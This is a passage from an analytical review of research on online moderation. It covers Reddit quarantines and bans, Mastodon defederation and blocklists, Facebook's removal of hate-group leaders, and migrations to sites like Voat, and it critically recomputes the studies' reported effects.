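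People may also bring hostility with them when they join a new community. Habib and colleagues trained models to predict which subreddits would become hateful or dangerous. Using only data from the first quarter of each subreddit's life, their best model was right 89% of the time, compared with 58% for always guessing the most common category. The most useful predictor was how many of a subreddit's members were also active in hateful or banned communities. These members may have made the subreddit worse, or they may have joined because it already suited them. The predictor is equally useful in either case to an administrator deciding which communities to watch.

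### What quarantine changed on Reddit

Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum with more than 250,000 subscribers, on September 28, 2018, and r/The_Donald nine months later. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that the number of newcomers fell by 79.5% in r/TheRedPill and by 58% in r/The_Donald. They found no sign that the warning screen had caused a Streisand effect, in which people seek out material because someone has tried to hide it.

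The researchers counted people as newcomers if they had not posted earlier in the study, and set aside the first 30 days to identify existing members. Some of these "newcomers" must have been old members returning after a break. Such returns would have been most common in the early months, before the quarantine, so the method probably exaggerates the decline somewhat. But the same error would affect the 100 comparison communities chosen for each forum. The researchers ran the same analysis on all of them and checked where the quarantined forum's change fell among the results. Both declines were far more extreme than chance differences among the comparison communities would produce.

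Existing members posted 52% less in r/TheRedPill and almost 4% more in r/The_Donald, an increase that was not unusual among its comparison communities. Members of neither forum changed how often they used the misogynistic or racist terms that the researchers tracked. Reddit had told r/TheRedPill's moderators that the quarantine would end only after a sustained reduction in misogyny. Its members did use slightly fewer misogynistic terms for a short time, mostly because they were busy criticizing the administrators and planning for a possible ban, but they soon went back to their usual subjects.

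If posting halves and the share of misogynistic posts stays the same, the number of misogynistic posts also halves. r/TheRedPill therefore produced much less misogyny after the quarantine, though its remaining posts were no milder. r/The_Donald produced about as much racism as before, but its audience included far fewer new people.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues also checked whether members had moved their posting to neighboring subreddits. Only 9 of the 100 comparison communities for r/The_Donald had a significant rise in posting, and 2 had a significant rise in newcomers. None of those for r/TheRedPill had a significant rise in newcomers. Declines were more common. Posting fell significantly in 60 of r/TheRedPill's comparison communities and 26 of r/The_Donald's. The researchers think the quarantines may have dampened activity there too, but Reddit changed its quarantine policy and quarantined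 other communities at the same time as r/TheRedPill, so that forum's quarantine may not be the cause. The results make large-scale displacement into these subreddits unlikely, but they don't show whether the members who posted there became more abusive, because the researchers counted posts and newcomers there and did not track hateful language.

The researchers also looked for organized departures and found no official call to leave r/TheRedPill in the six months after its quarantine. In November 2019, a moderator of r/The_Donald asked members to bookmark an outside website, which later became the community's home. When the researchers repeated their analysis using only the months before that request, the number of newcomers still fell by about 60%.

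Habib and colleagues measured offensive comments with a classifier instead of a word list, and they too found no significant change in members' behavior after quarantines. But several months later, members of quarantined communities became considerably more active in other hateful subreddits. Reddit may have banned some of the quarantined communities by then, so the bans could have caused the increase. Still, the increase shows that neighboring subreddits that are calm for six months may not stay calm.

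Quarantine could also work by making members reconsider their views. Some who began to doubt might turn up on r/exredpill, which helps people leave the "manosphere", a loose collection of anti-feminist movements that includes r/TheRedPill. In *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025) looked for them there in the 120 days after each of two rounds of quarantine. The first, in 2018, covered r/TheRedPill and r/Braincels (a forum for self-described involuntarily celibate men), and the second, in 2020, covered r/MGTOW ("Men Going Their Own Way"). The researchers used r/exredpill's history and 48 other subreddits with similar users to estimate what would have happened without the quarantines.

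Activity in r/exredpill was 15% above the estimate after the first round and 39% above it after the second, but both differences were within the range of chance. The number of newcomers did not change detectably either. The most hopeful result was a 25% rise in people arriving from r/TheRedPill and r/Braincels, with a p-value of 0.045. Taken alone, this would just pass the usual threshold of 0.05. But the researchers had tested three outcomes for two events, and with six tests there is a fair chance that one will pass by luck. A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

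0.05 / 6 ≈ 0.0083

The rise falls well short of this stricter threshold, and Russo and colleagues treat it as probably spurious. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, and they count only people who posted, so they miss any doubtful member who read the recovery forum without posting. But they found clear increases after bans of related communities, so their method can detect a large effect. They suggest that a ban breaks up friendships and exposes people to other opinions, while a quarantine leaves the group's friendships in place. This would also help explain why members' language stayed the same, since they were still talking to the same people, who still approved of it.

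### Servers that cut one another off

Reddit can quarantine a community because one company runs the whole site. Mastodon, free software that anyone can use to run a social media server, has no central operator. Its servers exchange posts much as email providers exchange messages, so someone with an account on one server can follow and reply to people on thousands of others. Servers running Mastodon and compatible programs form a network called the Fediverse. Each server's administrators write its rules and can delete posts or suspend accounts only on their own server.

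If users of another server are abusive, a server's administrators can complain to that server's administrators, put up with the abuse, filter some of the incoming posts, or defederate, which means refusing to exchange posts with that server. On Mastodon, defederating also removes the follows between the two servers' users. The blocked server stays online, keeps its rules, and can still exchange posts with every server that has not blocked it. This makes local norms more independent than they are on Reddit, because only outside institutions such as the law have authority over an individual server.

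That independence had an early test in 2019, when Gab, a social network popular with the far right, moved to Mastodon's software. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) reports that Gab's server rapidly spread hate speech to others after it joined the network. Posts routinely flow between Mastodon servers, even when the servers have completely different rules, whereas a post in one subreddit normally stays there unless someone copies it. No central authority could refuse Gab entry, so each server had to protect its own users.

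In *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024) examined 214 defederation events from 2021 and 2022 to find out how such blocks affect people on both sides. They chose accounts that had replied to someone on the other server in the three months before the block, since the block cut these users off from people they had talked to. This left 258 accounts on blocked servers and 150 on the servers that blocked them. They matched each account with an unaffected one that had posted and replied about as much, then used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups changed from the 13 weeks before the block to the 13 weeks after it.

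Users of blocked servers posted about 21% less than they otherwise would have, with an uncertainty range of about 11% to 31%. A typical account went from 24.9 posts a week to 19.6. The researchers found no measurable change on the blocking servers and conclude that administrators can defederate without driving away their own users. This is plausible, but the group on blocking servers was small, and its results are consistent with anything from a 22% fall to a 7% rise, so a moderate loss of activity remains possible.

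Toxicity did not change detectably on either side, and there was no sign that blocked users retaliated or became more polite. This is unsurprising, because the software does not tell users that another server has blocked theirs, or why. As with r/TheRedPill, less posting at the same level of toxicity should mean fewer toxic posts in total, unless the users made up the difference through new accounts on other servers. Colglazier and colleagues did not follow users who moved.

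The results may also not apply to the worst servers. To isolate the effect of a single block, the researchers excluded accounts affected by defederation on more than one day. Many administrators will usually block a notorious server over weeks or months, so this rule would tend to remove its users from the study. Losing contact with most of the network is a harsher penalty than losing contact with one server out of thousands, and it might drive people away altogether or leave behind a smaller group with nobody to restrain it. The researchers also saw only public posts, so they would have missed harassment by private message.

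### How complete the isolation is

A server becomes isolated only if many others separately decide to block it. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, examined 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 of them published a list of the servers they block, and only 169 of those gave reasons. Of the servers with at least 1,000 users, 45% published a list, compared with 14% of those with fewer than 25. The administrator of a small new server may therefore have to learn from experience which servers are abusive, or copy a shared list whose sources are often secret.

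Shared blocklists make isolation more complete by combining many separate judgments into something like a common policy. One, Seirdy Tier-0, includes a server only if it appears on at least 15 of 27 other lists. Such a list is a kind of backstop that servers create themselves, but it binds only those that adopt it. Some of the 12 moderators whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed worried that too much blocking would hurt new servers still learning to moderate, or minorities whose opponents report them in bad faith.

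Size also protects a server from isolation. Two of the moderators wanted to block mastodon.social, a very large server that they considered badly moderated, but blocking it would have cut their own users off from a huge number of people. A large server can do more harm than a small one with the same proportion of abusive users, but blocking it also cuts off more people. Isolation that depends on voluntary blocks will therefore tend to be strictest with small servers, which can do less harm.

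Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion*, tried to measure the combined effect of all these decisions. They studied 5,413 servers from August 2023 to July 2024, combining daily records of blocks with a snapshot of who followed whom. Although new servers kept joining, about 98.6% of pairs of servers kept the same relationship from one day to the next. The researchers then simulated the spread of a piece of information, dividing the servers into those that actively blocked others and those that mostly received blocks. Information passed easily between servers in the same group, but crossed to the other group only when a large enough share of a server's neighbors already had it.

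In the simulation, information that started on a mostly blocked server did not easily reach the servers that did the blocking. When the researchers treated the blocked links as open, information spread further and the two groups became less separate. Some separation remained because users in the two groups did not follow one another enough to carry information across, so the blocks reinforced a division that users' own choices had partly created.

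Arregui-García and colleagues conclude that the blocks isolate servers that violate norms, but their data support a narrower claim. Of the 5,413 servers, 4,848 were blocked at least once during the year, and nine servers in ten can't all be harmful. Being in the mostly blocked group is therefore weak evidence of how a server's users behave. The spread of information is also simulated, and the model treats a recipe and a racial slur alike. When the simulation made transmission between neighbors easiest, information that started in the mostly blocked group still reached about 80% of that group. If the harmful servers in the group are connected in the same way, blocking would keep their material away from everyone else, but they could still share it with one another.

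### Fewer recruits, smaller audiences

The most consistent effect of isolation on Reddit was to reduce recruitment, and this takes time to reduce harm. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, loses 5% of them each month, and gains 50 new ones, so that its size is steady. A quarantine then cuts the number of newcomers by 79.5%, as in r/TheRedPill, to about 10 a month. After t months the forum has

N(t) = 205 + 795 × 0.95ᵗ

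members. That is about 790 after six months and 437 after two years, on the way to a new steady size of 205. If each member goes on making 10 harmful posts a month, the total falls from 10,000 to about 7,900 after six months and 4,400 after two years, although nobody's behavior has improved. Chandrasekharan and colleagues followed each forum for only six months, and Reddit banned r/The_Donald a year after quarantining it, so nobody saw the longer-term effect there. The calculation also assumes that people who leave stop making harmful posts, and that people who would have joined don't find a similar group somewhere else.

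Isolation reduces exposure much faster. People who aren't looking for a quarantined subreddit are unlikely to see it, and when one server blocks another, its users stop receiving the other's posts. This helps most when the harm comes from seeing the material, as when someone opens an app and finds a stream of slurs. It does less for people whom members of the isolated group target, since those members can still open accounts on a server that hasn't blocked them.

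Isolation does least for people whom the material harms wherever it is hosted. In 2023, researchers at Stanford reported finding child sexual abuse material on federated servers. Among the servers whose administrators gave Zhang and colleagues reasons for their blocks, a third cited such material. The moderators they interviewed found these cases easy to decide, and a block spares their users from seeing the images. But the server that hosts the images can keep them online and go on exchanging them with any server that accepts its posts. The children in the images are outsiders in the same sense as the woman about whom a forum's chatbot invents humiliating stories. Helping these children requires removing the material, which administrators of other servers have no power to do.

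## What happened on Reddit after it banned communities

When Reddit bans a community, the harm on its pages stops at once, but its members usually keep their accounts and can post elsewhere on the site. If the community had been containing their hostility, banning it should push that hostility into other forums. Researchers have tested this mainly on two rounds of bans, in 2015 and 2020.

### Two forums closed in 2015

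On June 10, 2015, Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, a forum with about 150,000 subscribers that mocked photographs of overweight people. That August it banned r/CoonTown, a racist forum with more than 20,000 subscribers. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) studied both bans using the nearly 670 million posts and comments people made on Reddit in 2015.

The study drew its lists of hateful words from the forums. A program compared each forum's vocabulary with a random sample of Reddit and picked the 100 most distinctive terms. Some of these, such as "IQ" and "cellulite", are usually harmless elsewhere, so two researchers read ten random uses of each term, with a third to break ties, and kept only the words that people used mostly to express hatred. This left 18 words for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown.

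The researchers then looked for users to compare with each forum's members, defined as anyone with at least five posts there. They listed the 200 other subreddits where the forum's members were most likely to post. They then matched each member with the user of those subreddits whose account was most similar in age, number of posts and karma (votes from other users).

| After the ban | r/fatpeoplehate members | Their matches | r/CoonTown members | Their matches |
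|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped posting | 21.2% | 10.5% | 19.3% | 15.7% |
| Deleted their account | 12.0% | 11.2% | 21.3% | 13.4% |

Members of the banned communities left Reddit at a higher rate than the users they were matched with. Members of r/fatpeoplehate mostly abandoned their accounts, while members of r/CoonTown were more likely to delete them. Departures were counted by account, so someone who opened a new account and carried on as before would count as having left.

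Members who stayed posted about as often as their matches but used far fewer hateful words than before. Before the ban, r/fatpeoplehate members used 1.3 more hateful words per 1,000 than their matches did, and afterward only 0.1 more. For r/CoonTown, the gap shrank from 4.0 to 0.8. These falls of 91% and 81% are the source of the much-quoted finding that hate speech dropped by at least 80%. With the unfiltered lists of 100 terms, the falls were 82% and 59%, so the claim holds for r/CoonTown only with the filtered list. To test whether chance could explain the results, the researchers repeated the analysis as if Reddit had banned other pairs of similar subreddits, and they rarely found drops as large.

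Chandrasekharan and colleagues also asked whether members took their hostility to other subreddits. They looked for subreddits where members of each banned community had posted before the ban and at least doubled their posting afterward. They found 1,201 for r/fatpeoplehate and 275 for r/CoonTown. Many members of r/fatpeoplehate moved to forums about video games or television. Others went to r/RoastMe, where people post pictures of themselves and ask to be insulted, much like the comedy forum's weekly thread. Members of r/CoonTown went to subreddits such as r/The_Donald and r/BlackCrimeMatters, where racism was already common or at least familiar.

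An interrupted time series analysis showed no significant change in the use of hateful words in these subreddits, by either newcomers or existing members. This is what one would expect if newcomers adopt the norms they find, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that r/fatpeoplehate had been keeping a fixed amount of hostility away from everyone else. But the test could easily have missed a modest increase. Hateful words did become more common in the subreddits that r/CoonTown members moved to, but the researchers discounted this rise because similar spikes had occurred before the ban. They also left every subreddit that members entered for the first time out of the analysis.

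### How neighboring forums responded

Saleem and Ruths (2018), in *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community*, looked more closely at r/fatpeoplehate over the two months before and after its ban. They compared 13,916 members, defined as people who had commented there more than in any other subreddit, with an equally large random sample of Reddit users. About 1.75 times as many members as random users stopped commenting, close to the doubling Chandrasekharan and colleagues found with a different comparison group.

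Saleem and Ruths found 99 subreddits that the members had created as replacements, with names like r/ObesePeopleDislike. Reddit banned most of them within a day or two, and the rest attracted few visitors. Reddit had a large advantage because a replacement was only useful if it was on Reddit's own site and members could find it, which meant Reddit's employees could find it too.

After the ban, volunteer moderators did much of the work of containing displaced users. r/fatlogic, which criticized what it regarded as excuses for being overweight, received so many angry arrivals that its moderators closed it to the public for a few days, partly because they feared Reddit would mistake it for the new home of the banned r/fatpeoplehate. At r/fatpeoplestories and r/loseit, a support group for people trying to lose weight, members voted down more comments than usual and moderators deleted more. The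 ban probably sent abuse directly to the kind of people r/fatpeoplehate had existed to mock. The surge soon passed, but it would likely have lasted longer if the moderators had been absent or sympathetic to the arrivals.

One less reassuring result from Saleem and Ruths is that members' unpopular comments were more often hateful after the ban. An expert read 100 of the members' comments that other users had voted down before the ban and 100 from after it, and the number expressing hatred of fat people rose from 13 to 25. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, although a single reader made all the judgments. The samples show the share of unpopular comments that were hateful, not the total number. For example, if members had 1,000 comments voted down before the ban and 520 afterward, these rates would give 130 hateful comments in each period. Saleem and Ruths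 found that members were commenting less and that a smaller share of their comments was unpopular, so the total may not have risen. They say they cannot tell whether the ban reduced fat-shaming on Reddit as a whole.

Habib and colleagues are more pessimistic. They found that members made offensive comments at about the same rate after a ban as before it, and stayed very active in other hateful subreddits. They appear to have counted comments in the banned forum itself, which should have biased the results toward a drop after the ban. Either members were equally offensive elsewhere, or the classifier for offensive comments was too crude to detect the change. I doubt the classifier is the whole explanation, because the measure of activity in other hateful subreddits does not depend on it.

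### The ban of 2,000 forums in 2020

On June 29, 2020, Reddit closed about 2,000 subreddits, including r/The_Donald and r/ChapoTrapHouse, a left-wing forum that had more comments than any other subreddit closed that day. Reddit left the members' accounts open, so researchers could follow what they did next.

Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, studied the 15 largest of the banned forums. They compared 16,828 people who had commented in at least one of these forums every month from December 2019 to March 2020 with about 17,000 users of three large general forums, r/AskReddit, r/worldnews and r/politics. They used a program called Detoxify to score the toxicity of every comment from 0 to 1. They then averaged each person's scores for comments outside the banned forums over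 the seven months before the ban and the seven months after it.

About 15.6% of the members stopped commenting on Reddit, compared with 2% of the comparison group. Those who left had been somewhat more toxic than those who stayed. Among those who stayed, the average toxicity score fell from 0.147 to 0.141, while the comparison group's fell from 0.120 to 0.119. Cima and colleagues estimate that the ban reduced toxicity by 4.1%. This is a small improvement, and those who stayed were still clearly more toxic than ordinary users.

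The average also doesn't show that some members got worse. Scores rose by more than 0.1 for about 5% of members, or roughly 700 people. The researchers describe this as an increase of over 70%, but they get that figure by dividing 0.1 by the whole group's average score. Someone who went from 0.30 to 0.41 would be among the 700 even though their score rose by only 37%.

They also report that, among people whose scores changed by more than 0.25, increases outweighed decreases in 11 of the 15 forums, which they interpret as resentment of the ban. But a score cannot go below zero, so anyone who started at the average of 0.147 could rise by 0.25 and could not fall by that much. Most of the extreme changes in the comparison group were increases too. Extreme changes were much rarer in that group, affecting only about 0.2% of users, which is better evidence for a backlash.

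These angrier users seem to have had limited influence. Only 16% of members became both more toxic and more active, while 38% became less toxic and less active, and other users did not reward the added toxicity with more votes. Limited influence across the platform may not help a person whom one of the 700 harasses.

### Leaving the banned forums out

In *Can hate speech be banned online?*, Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) used nearly every Reddit comment from 2020, about 1.9 billion after removing automated accounts. Reddit never published the full list of banned forums, so they reconstructed the names of the 112 that had more than 100 daily users. They defined members as anyone who had commented in one of these forums between January and March, about 190,000 people. They measured hate speech with a dictionary of slurs and, like Cima and colleagues, ignored everything written in the banned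 forums.

After the ban, members used 0.384 fewer slurs per 1,000 comments than they otherwise would have. Di Lizia and Shevchenko call this a reduction of about 20%, which they say is relative to the members' own average before the ban. But the average in their results table, 1.86, matches the average for all users. In the same set of comments, members averaged 3.81 slurs per 1,000 and everyone else 1.76, so the reduction relative to the members' own average is closer to 10%.

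Most of the reduction remains when the researchers compare people within the same discussion thread, where the estimate is 0.304. Members therefore used fewer slurs in the same conversations as other people, and had not simply moved to politer forums. The researchers found no effect when they ran their analysis on similar forums that Reddit had not banned.

The decline took about ten weeks to level off, which is slow for a reaction to a single announcement. Di Lizia and Shevchenko suspect that the norms of the banned forums had been influencing what members wrote elsewhere, and that this influence stopped when the forums closed. If so, the forums had been spreading harm while they were open. Rajadesingan and colleagues found no such influence, but they looked only at people's first month in a new community. Their result doesn't necessarily contradict this explanation, since a habit that takes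 ten weeks to fade could well take more than a month to form.

People who had made only a small part of their comments in the banned forums improved about as much as people who had made most of them there, although the heavy users should have changed more if exposure were the cause. Reddit's new rule against hate speech, announced on the same day, could be responsible for some of the decline. If stricter enforcement removed a fifth of all slurs, whoever wrote them, members' use would fall by about 0.76 per 1,000 comments and everyone else's by about 0.35. The difference of 0.41 is very near the estimate. Comparing people in the same thread would not remove this problem, since members used more slurs to begin with. However, Di Lizia and Shevchenko report similar results from a model of proportional changes, which is evidence against such a uniform effect.

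The most committed members also commented more elsewhere. The paper puts the increase at 10% in its introduction and about 5% in its results section. It comes from left-wing members, who commented about 15% more, while right-wing members showed no change. More comments with fewer slurs in each could leave the total almost where it was. If comments rise by 10% and slurs per comment fall by 10%, the number of slurs is

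1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99

of what it was before. With a 5% rise and a 20% fall it is 0.84. So other communities probably received somewhat fewer slurs from these people after the ban, or about as many.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko measured how often members of the banned communities replied to one another elsewhere on Reddit, to see whether they had regrouped there. These replies jumped in the week after the ban, probably because members were discussing it, and then returned to normal. Other users did not start replying to members more often. The researchers conclude that there was no significant spillover, which is reasonable as a claim about contact, but they have not yet measured whether users who encountered former members became more hostile.

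The two studies of the 2020 bans seem to disagree about whether users left Reddit. Di Lizia and Shevchenko report no unusual exit, even among committed members, whereas Cima and colleagues found that nearly one in six regulars left. Some of the difference comes from whom they counted, since a single comment was enough to include someone in the larger study. The results may also be closer than they look, because Di Lizia and Shevchenko measure departures by week. They report that the share of committed members who disappeared each week was within half a percentage point of the share for everyone else. A half-point gap lasting 26 weeks would add up to 13 points, almost exactly the gap that Cima and colleagues found.

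### Why 80% became 20%

The estimate for 2015 is at least four times the one for 2020, and most of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted. Chandrasekharan and colleagues compared members' language across all of Reddit before and after the ban. Only the "before" figure included posts in the hateful forum, because the forum no longer existed after the ban.

Suppose a member writes 1,000 comments before the ban, 600 of them in a hateful forum, and another 1,000 after the ban.

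| Where she comments | Comments | Slurs per 1,000 comments | Slurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the forum, before the ban | 600 | 50 | 30 |
| Elsewhere on Reddit, before the ban | 400 | 5 | 2 |
| Elsewhere on Reddit, after the ban | 1,000 | 4 | 4 |

Across all of Reddit, her rate falls from 32 slurs per 1,000 comments to 4, a drop of 87.5%. Outside the forum, it falls from 5 to 4, a drop of 20%. If the ban had not changed her behavior elsewhere, and she had kept using 5 slurs per 1,000 comments, her rate across Reddit would still have fallen from 32 to 5, a drop of 84%.

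In general, if a member makes a share p of her comments in the forum, with a rate of f slurs there and g elsewhere, her overall rate before the ban is

p × f + (1 − p) × g

and closing the forum reduces it to g even if she doesn't change at all. Di Lizia and Shevchenko's figures give an idea of the size of this effect. In early 2020, the average member used 12.7 slurs per 1,000 comments inside the banned forums and 4.9 outside. Someone who divided her comments equally would average 8.8, and would drop to 4.9, a fall of 44%, merely by losing access. The effect was probably much larger in 2015, because Chandrasekharan and colleagues had chosen their words for being unusually common in the two forums. More than half of the r/fatpeoplehate members whom Saleem and Ruths studied had made at least half of their comments there.

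The 80% figure is still useful because, for people who come across slurs on Reddit, the disappearance of a slur is equally welcome whether its forum closed or its author reconsidered. That figure combines the change inside the community with the change elsewhere on the platform, while the 20% figure covers only the change elsewhere. The two measures can move in opposite directions. The invented member writes 28 fewer slurs in total, but people outside the forum now get 4 instead of 2, because she spends all her time among them.

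The fair comparison with 2020 is the 2015 result for the subreddits that members moved into, where Chandrasekharan and colleagues found no significant change. The later study found a modest improvement outside the banned forums, so on this comparison bans did not become less effective between 2015 and 2020.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko make this criticism of both the 2017 study and an earlier paper by Cima and colleagues. It applies to the 2017 study, but not to the 2025 paper by Cima and colleagues, which excludes the banned forums. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025), which studies the same members, also excludes those forums. It explains that a forum has no posts after its ban, so only comments made elsewhere can show how a person has changed.

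The size of the estimates also depends heavily on how researchers detect hostility. Slurs are rare, so a change in their number barely moves an average toxicity score. Suppose a comment with a slur scores 0.9 and every other comment scores 0.14. If a member goes from 4 slurs per 1,000 comments to 3, her slurs fall by 25%, but her average score falls by only about half of one percent. Classifiers also react strongly to ordinary rudeness. Di Lizia and Shevchenko mention a post that called a politician an imbecile, with an expletive, and scored 0.99 on Perspective even though it contained no hate speech. Toxicity could therefore fall by 4% while slurs fall by 10% or 20%.

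The choice of comparison group probably explains little of the gap. Chandrasekharan and colleagues used people from nearby subreddits, while the later studies used general forums or everyone else on Reddit. In 2015 the comparison group showed no drop like the one among members, and in 2020 the toxicity of Cima and colleagues' comparison group changed by only 0.001. The choice would matter more if people in nearby subreddits had become more careful for fear that their communities would be banned next, as some told Chandrasekharan and colleagues they had. Their 2017 study would then understate the effect.

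Finally, the banned communities differed in focus. r/fatpeoplehate had one purpose, so its members had no particular reason to mention people's weight when they discussed something else, such as a video game. r/ChapoTrapHouse and r/The_Donald were political, and their members could continue the same arguments in dozens of other subreddits. Even among the communities banned in 2020, Cima and colleagues found that the fall in toxicity ranged from 0.002 for r/DebateAltRight to 0.019 for r/GenderCritical. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) also describes the effects of bans as varying by community, and notes that some members left for Voat and other sites, where their behavior would not appear in Reddit data.

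*The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a collection of data from before and after moderation took effect, includes several communities that platforms restricted more than once. Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald a year before banning it. Members who disliked the quarantine had time to leave before the ban, so a comparison that starts only a few months before the ban misses anyone who left earlier.

### Members who looked for a way out

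Losing a community might also lead some members to reconsider what they believed there. Russo and colleagues found an effect on the recovery forum r/exredpill after Reddit banned r/Braincels in October 2019 and r/MGTOW in August 2021. They had found no convincing effect after quarantines, using the same method and 120-day period.

| Change in r/exredpill | After the r/Braincels ban | After the r/MGTOW ban |
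|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments | +88.4% | +64.5% |
| People posting for the first time | +174.3% | +31.7% |
| First-time posters from the banned forum | +94.6% (46 people) | +22.8% (21 people) |

Toxicity in the forum did not rise after the newcomers arrived. Two of the researchers read 200 comments by newcomers and former members of the three anti-feminist forums, and 94% contained no attacks and no support for those movements.

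These large percentage increases represent very few people. r/Braincels had about 50,000 users in the researchers' data, so 46 extra arrivals is fewer than one in a thousand. For r/MGTOW, which had about 122,000, the share is less than one in five thousand. Russo and colleagues rightly call this a lower bound, because it misses silent readers, people who joined under a new name, and people who changed their minds without using a forum. Even if the true number were ten times as high, more than 99% of the members would have gone somewhere else or quietly given up the subject. A ban seems to help a few people leave a movement, which is worthwhile, but their leaving can't explain much of the fall in slurs.

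### The same question on Facebook

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Reddit, which has unusually active volunteer moderators. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) examines Facebook, using data that outside researchers cannot access. Both Thomas and Wahedi worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, which has an interest in showing that its methods work, and they could not share the individual records for others to check.

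Facebook removed the core members of hate organizations on six occasions, several hundred accounts at a time. Thomas and Wahedi followed 26,359 people who had recently seen or responded to those members' posts. The removals happened on different dates, so the researchers could compare people whose organization Facebook had disrupted with people whose organization it had not yet disrupted. The dates depended on how quickly investigators could gather evidence, not on how the audience was behaving, which makes this a better natural experiment than most of the Reddit bans.

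Before the removals, people in these audiences saw an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day. Afterward they saw almost half a post less per day, a decline of roughly 10%, and there was still a decline when the researchers excluded everything the removed accounts had written. The amount of hateful material that audience members posted also fell slightly, but they posted less of everything, and the hateful share of their comments did not change.

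The quarter of the audience who had seen the most of the organization's posts instead viewed and posted more hateful material at first, as a minority of Reddit users seem to have done in 2020. Within two months, they too were viewing and posting less of it than they would have without the removals. Cima and colleagues compared averages over seven months, so the angry minority they found could include both people who calmed down after a few weeks and people who never did.

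Reddit closed the communities where ordinary members met but let the people who ran them keep their accounts. Facebook instead removed the leaders who had been supplying and organizing the material, while their followers kept their accounts and friends. The Facebook result is therefore evidence on whether disrupting a hateful group improves the behavior of the people around it, but it does not replicate the Reddit studies.

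Thomas and Wahedi also try to infer what happened beyond Facebook. They argue that if the organization's closest followers had been able to find it on another platform, those followers would have immediately become less active on Facebook. Instead, they became more active. This evidence is suggestive at best, because someone angry about a removal can complain on Facebook and follow the banned leaders to another site on the same day.

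## Where banned communities went, and what they did there

To estimate the change in harm on other platforms, the last term in the sum, researchers have followed members of banned communities to the sites where they regrouped, usually by searching for the same usernames. This method misses people who changed their usernames or went somewhere the researchers did not look.

### Two communities that built their own sites

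Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed r/The_Donald and r/Incels (a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate) to websites their leaders set up. After Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald in 2019, its moderators created thedonald.win and promoted it at the top of the subreddit. Most members stayed on Reddit until February 26, 2020, when administrators removed some moderators and stopped most users from posting, four months before the formal ban. Reddit banned r/Incels on November 7, 2017, only two weeks after quarantining it, and a leading member then created incels.co.

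The researchers compared the last 120 days on Reddit with the first 120 days on the new site, leaving out the 15 days on either side of the move. They fitted a straight line to each period. Extending both lines to the date of the move gives these daily figures:

| Per day | r/The_Donald | thedonald.win | r/Incels | incels.co |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 26,650 | 12,234 | 4,840 | 2,189 |
| Active users | 7,593 | 2,819 | 960 | 183 |
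| Newcomers | 215 | 137 | 225 | 10 |

Both communities shrank sharply, and the incel forum almost stopped attracting new people. But some of the members it lost stayed on Reddit. r/Braincels, a similar forum there, reportedly became popular after the ban and stayed open for almost two more years.

Users of the new sites posted more, on average, than users of the old subreddits had, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that this was because the most active members were more likely to move. They matched 8,651 usernames between r/The_Donald and its new site. These people had averaged 127 posts in the 120 days before the move, compared with 37 for everyone in the subreddit, and a typical one posted about 43% less afterward. The most active quarter posted about 75% less than before, while the least active quarter posted twice as much. Part of that contrast arises because the researchers grouped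 people by their earlier activity, and someone who has been unusually active for four months will probably post less in the next four anyway.

To gauge how extreme each community was, the researchers measured toxicity in posts that mentioned its favorite targets, such as leftists or feminism. On thedonald.win, the share of these posts that scored as highly toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average. The share also rose by about a third among matched members, so the increase was not just a result of hostile members being more likely to move. On incels.co, the researchers found no significant change in toxicity, but they had only 286 matched members there and could easily have missed a moderate rise. Those members did use about 10% more hostile words than before, so the two communities may have differed less than the main result suggests.

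A higher toxic share does not have to mean more toxic posts. If r/The_Donald's posting fell by 54% and the toxic share rose by 42%, the number of toxic posts is

0.46 × 1.42 ≈ 0.65

of what it was, a fall of about a third. The jump also faded. The fitted trend fell by 0.006 points a day, enough to remove most of the 0.9 within the 120 days, although the decline was not significant among matched members. This study covers the community itself and one destination. It doesn't cover what members did elsewhere on Reddit, or on sites such as Gab.

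A site with looser rules can look more toxic even if nobody has become angrier, because members can write things that Reddit would have removed. Good Authority, a political science website, describes a study that compared Gab users whom Twitter had suspended with Gab users who had posted similar material on Twitter and kept their accounts. Both groups were writing under Gab's rules, so looser moderation cannot explain a difference between them. The suspended users became more than twice as likely to complain about content moderation and moved further toward extremism. Some of them may just have been posting on Gab what they would otherwise have posted on Twitter, but the result makes it harder to attribute all of the change to Gab's rules.

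Moving to a permissive site does not always make people more toxic, though. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, compared Twitter with Gettr, a rival popular on the far right. People whom Twitter had banned were five times as active on Gettr as people who used both sites. But people who used both were more toxic on Twitter than on Gettr, because on Twitter they could abuse their political opponents. Because a fringe site has fewer targets, moving hostile people there could reduce harm to outsiders even if the members encourage one another.

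### Two banned communities on Voat

Voat, a close copy of Reddit with very little moderation, opened in 2014 and shut down in December 2020. Several banned communities moved there at different times, so researchers can compare them. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) compares r/fatpeoplehate, which Reddit banned in 2015, with r/GreatAwakening, which it banned in September 2018. r/GreatAwakening was Reddit's largest forum for QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal of pedophiles plotting against Donald Trump.

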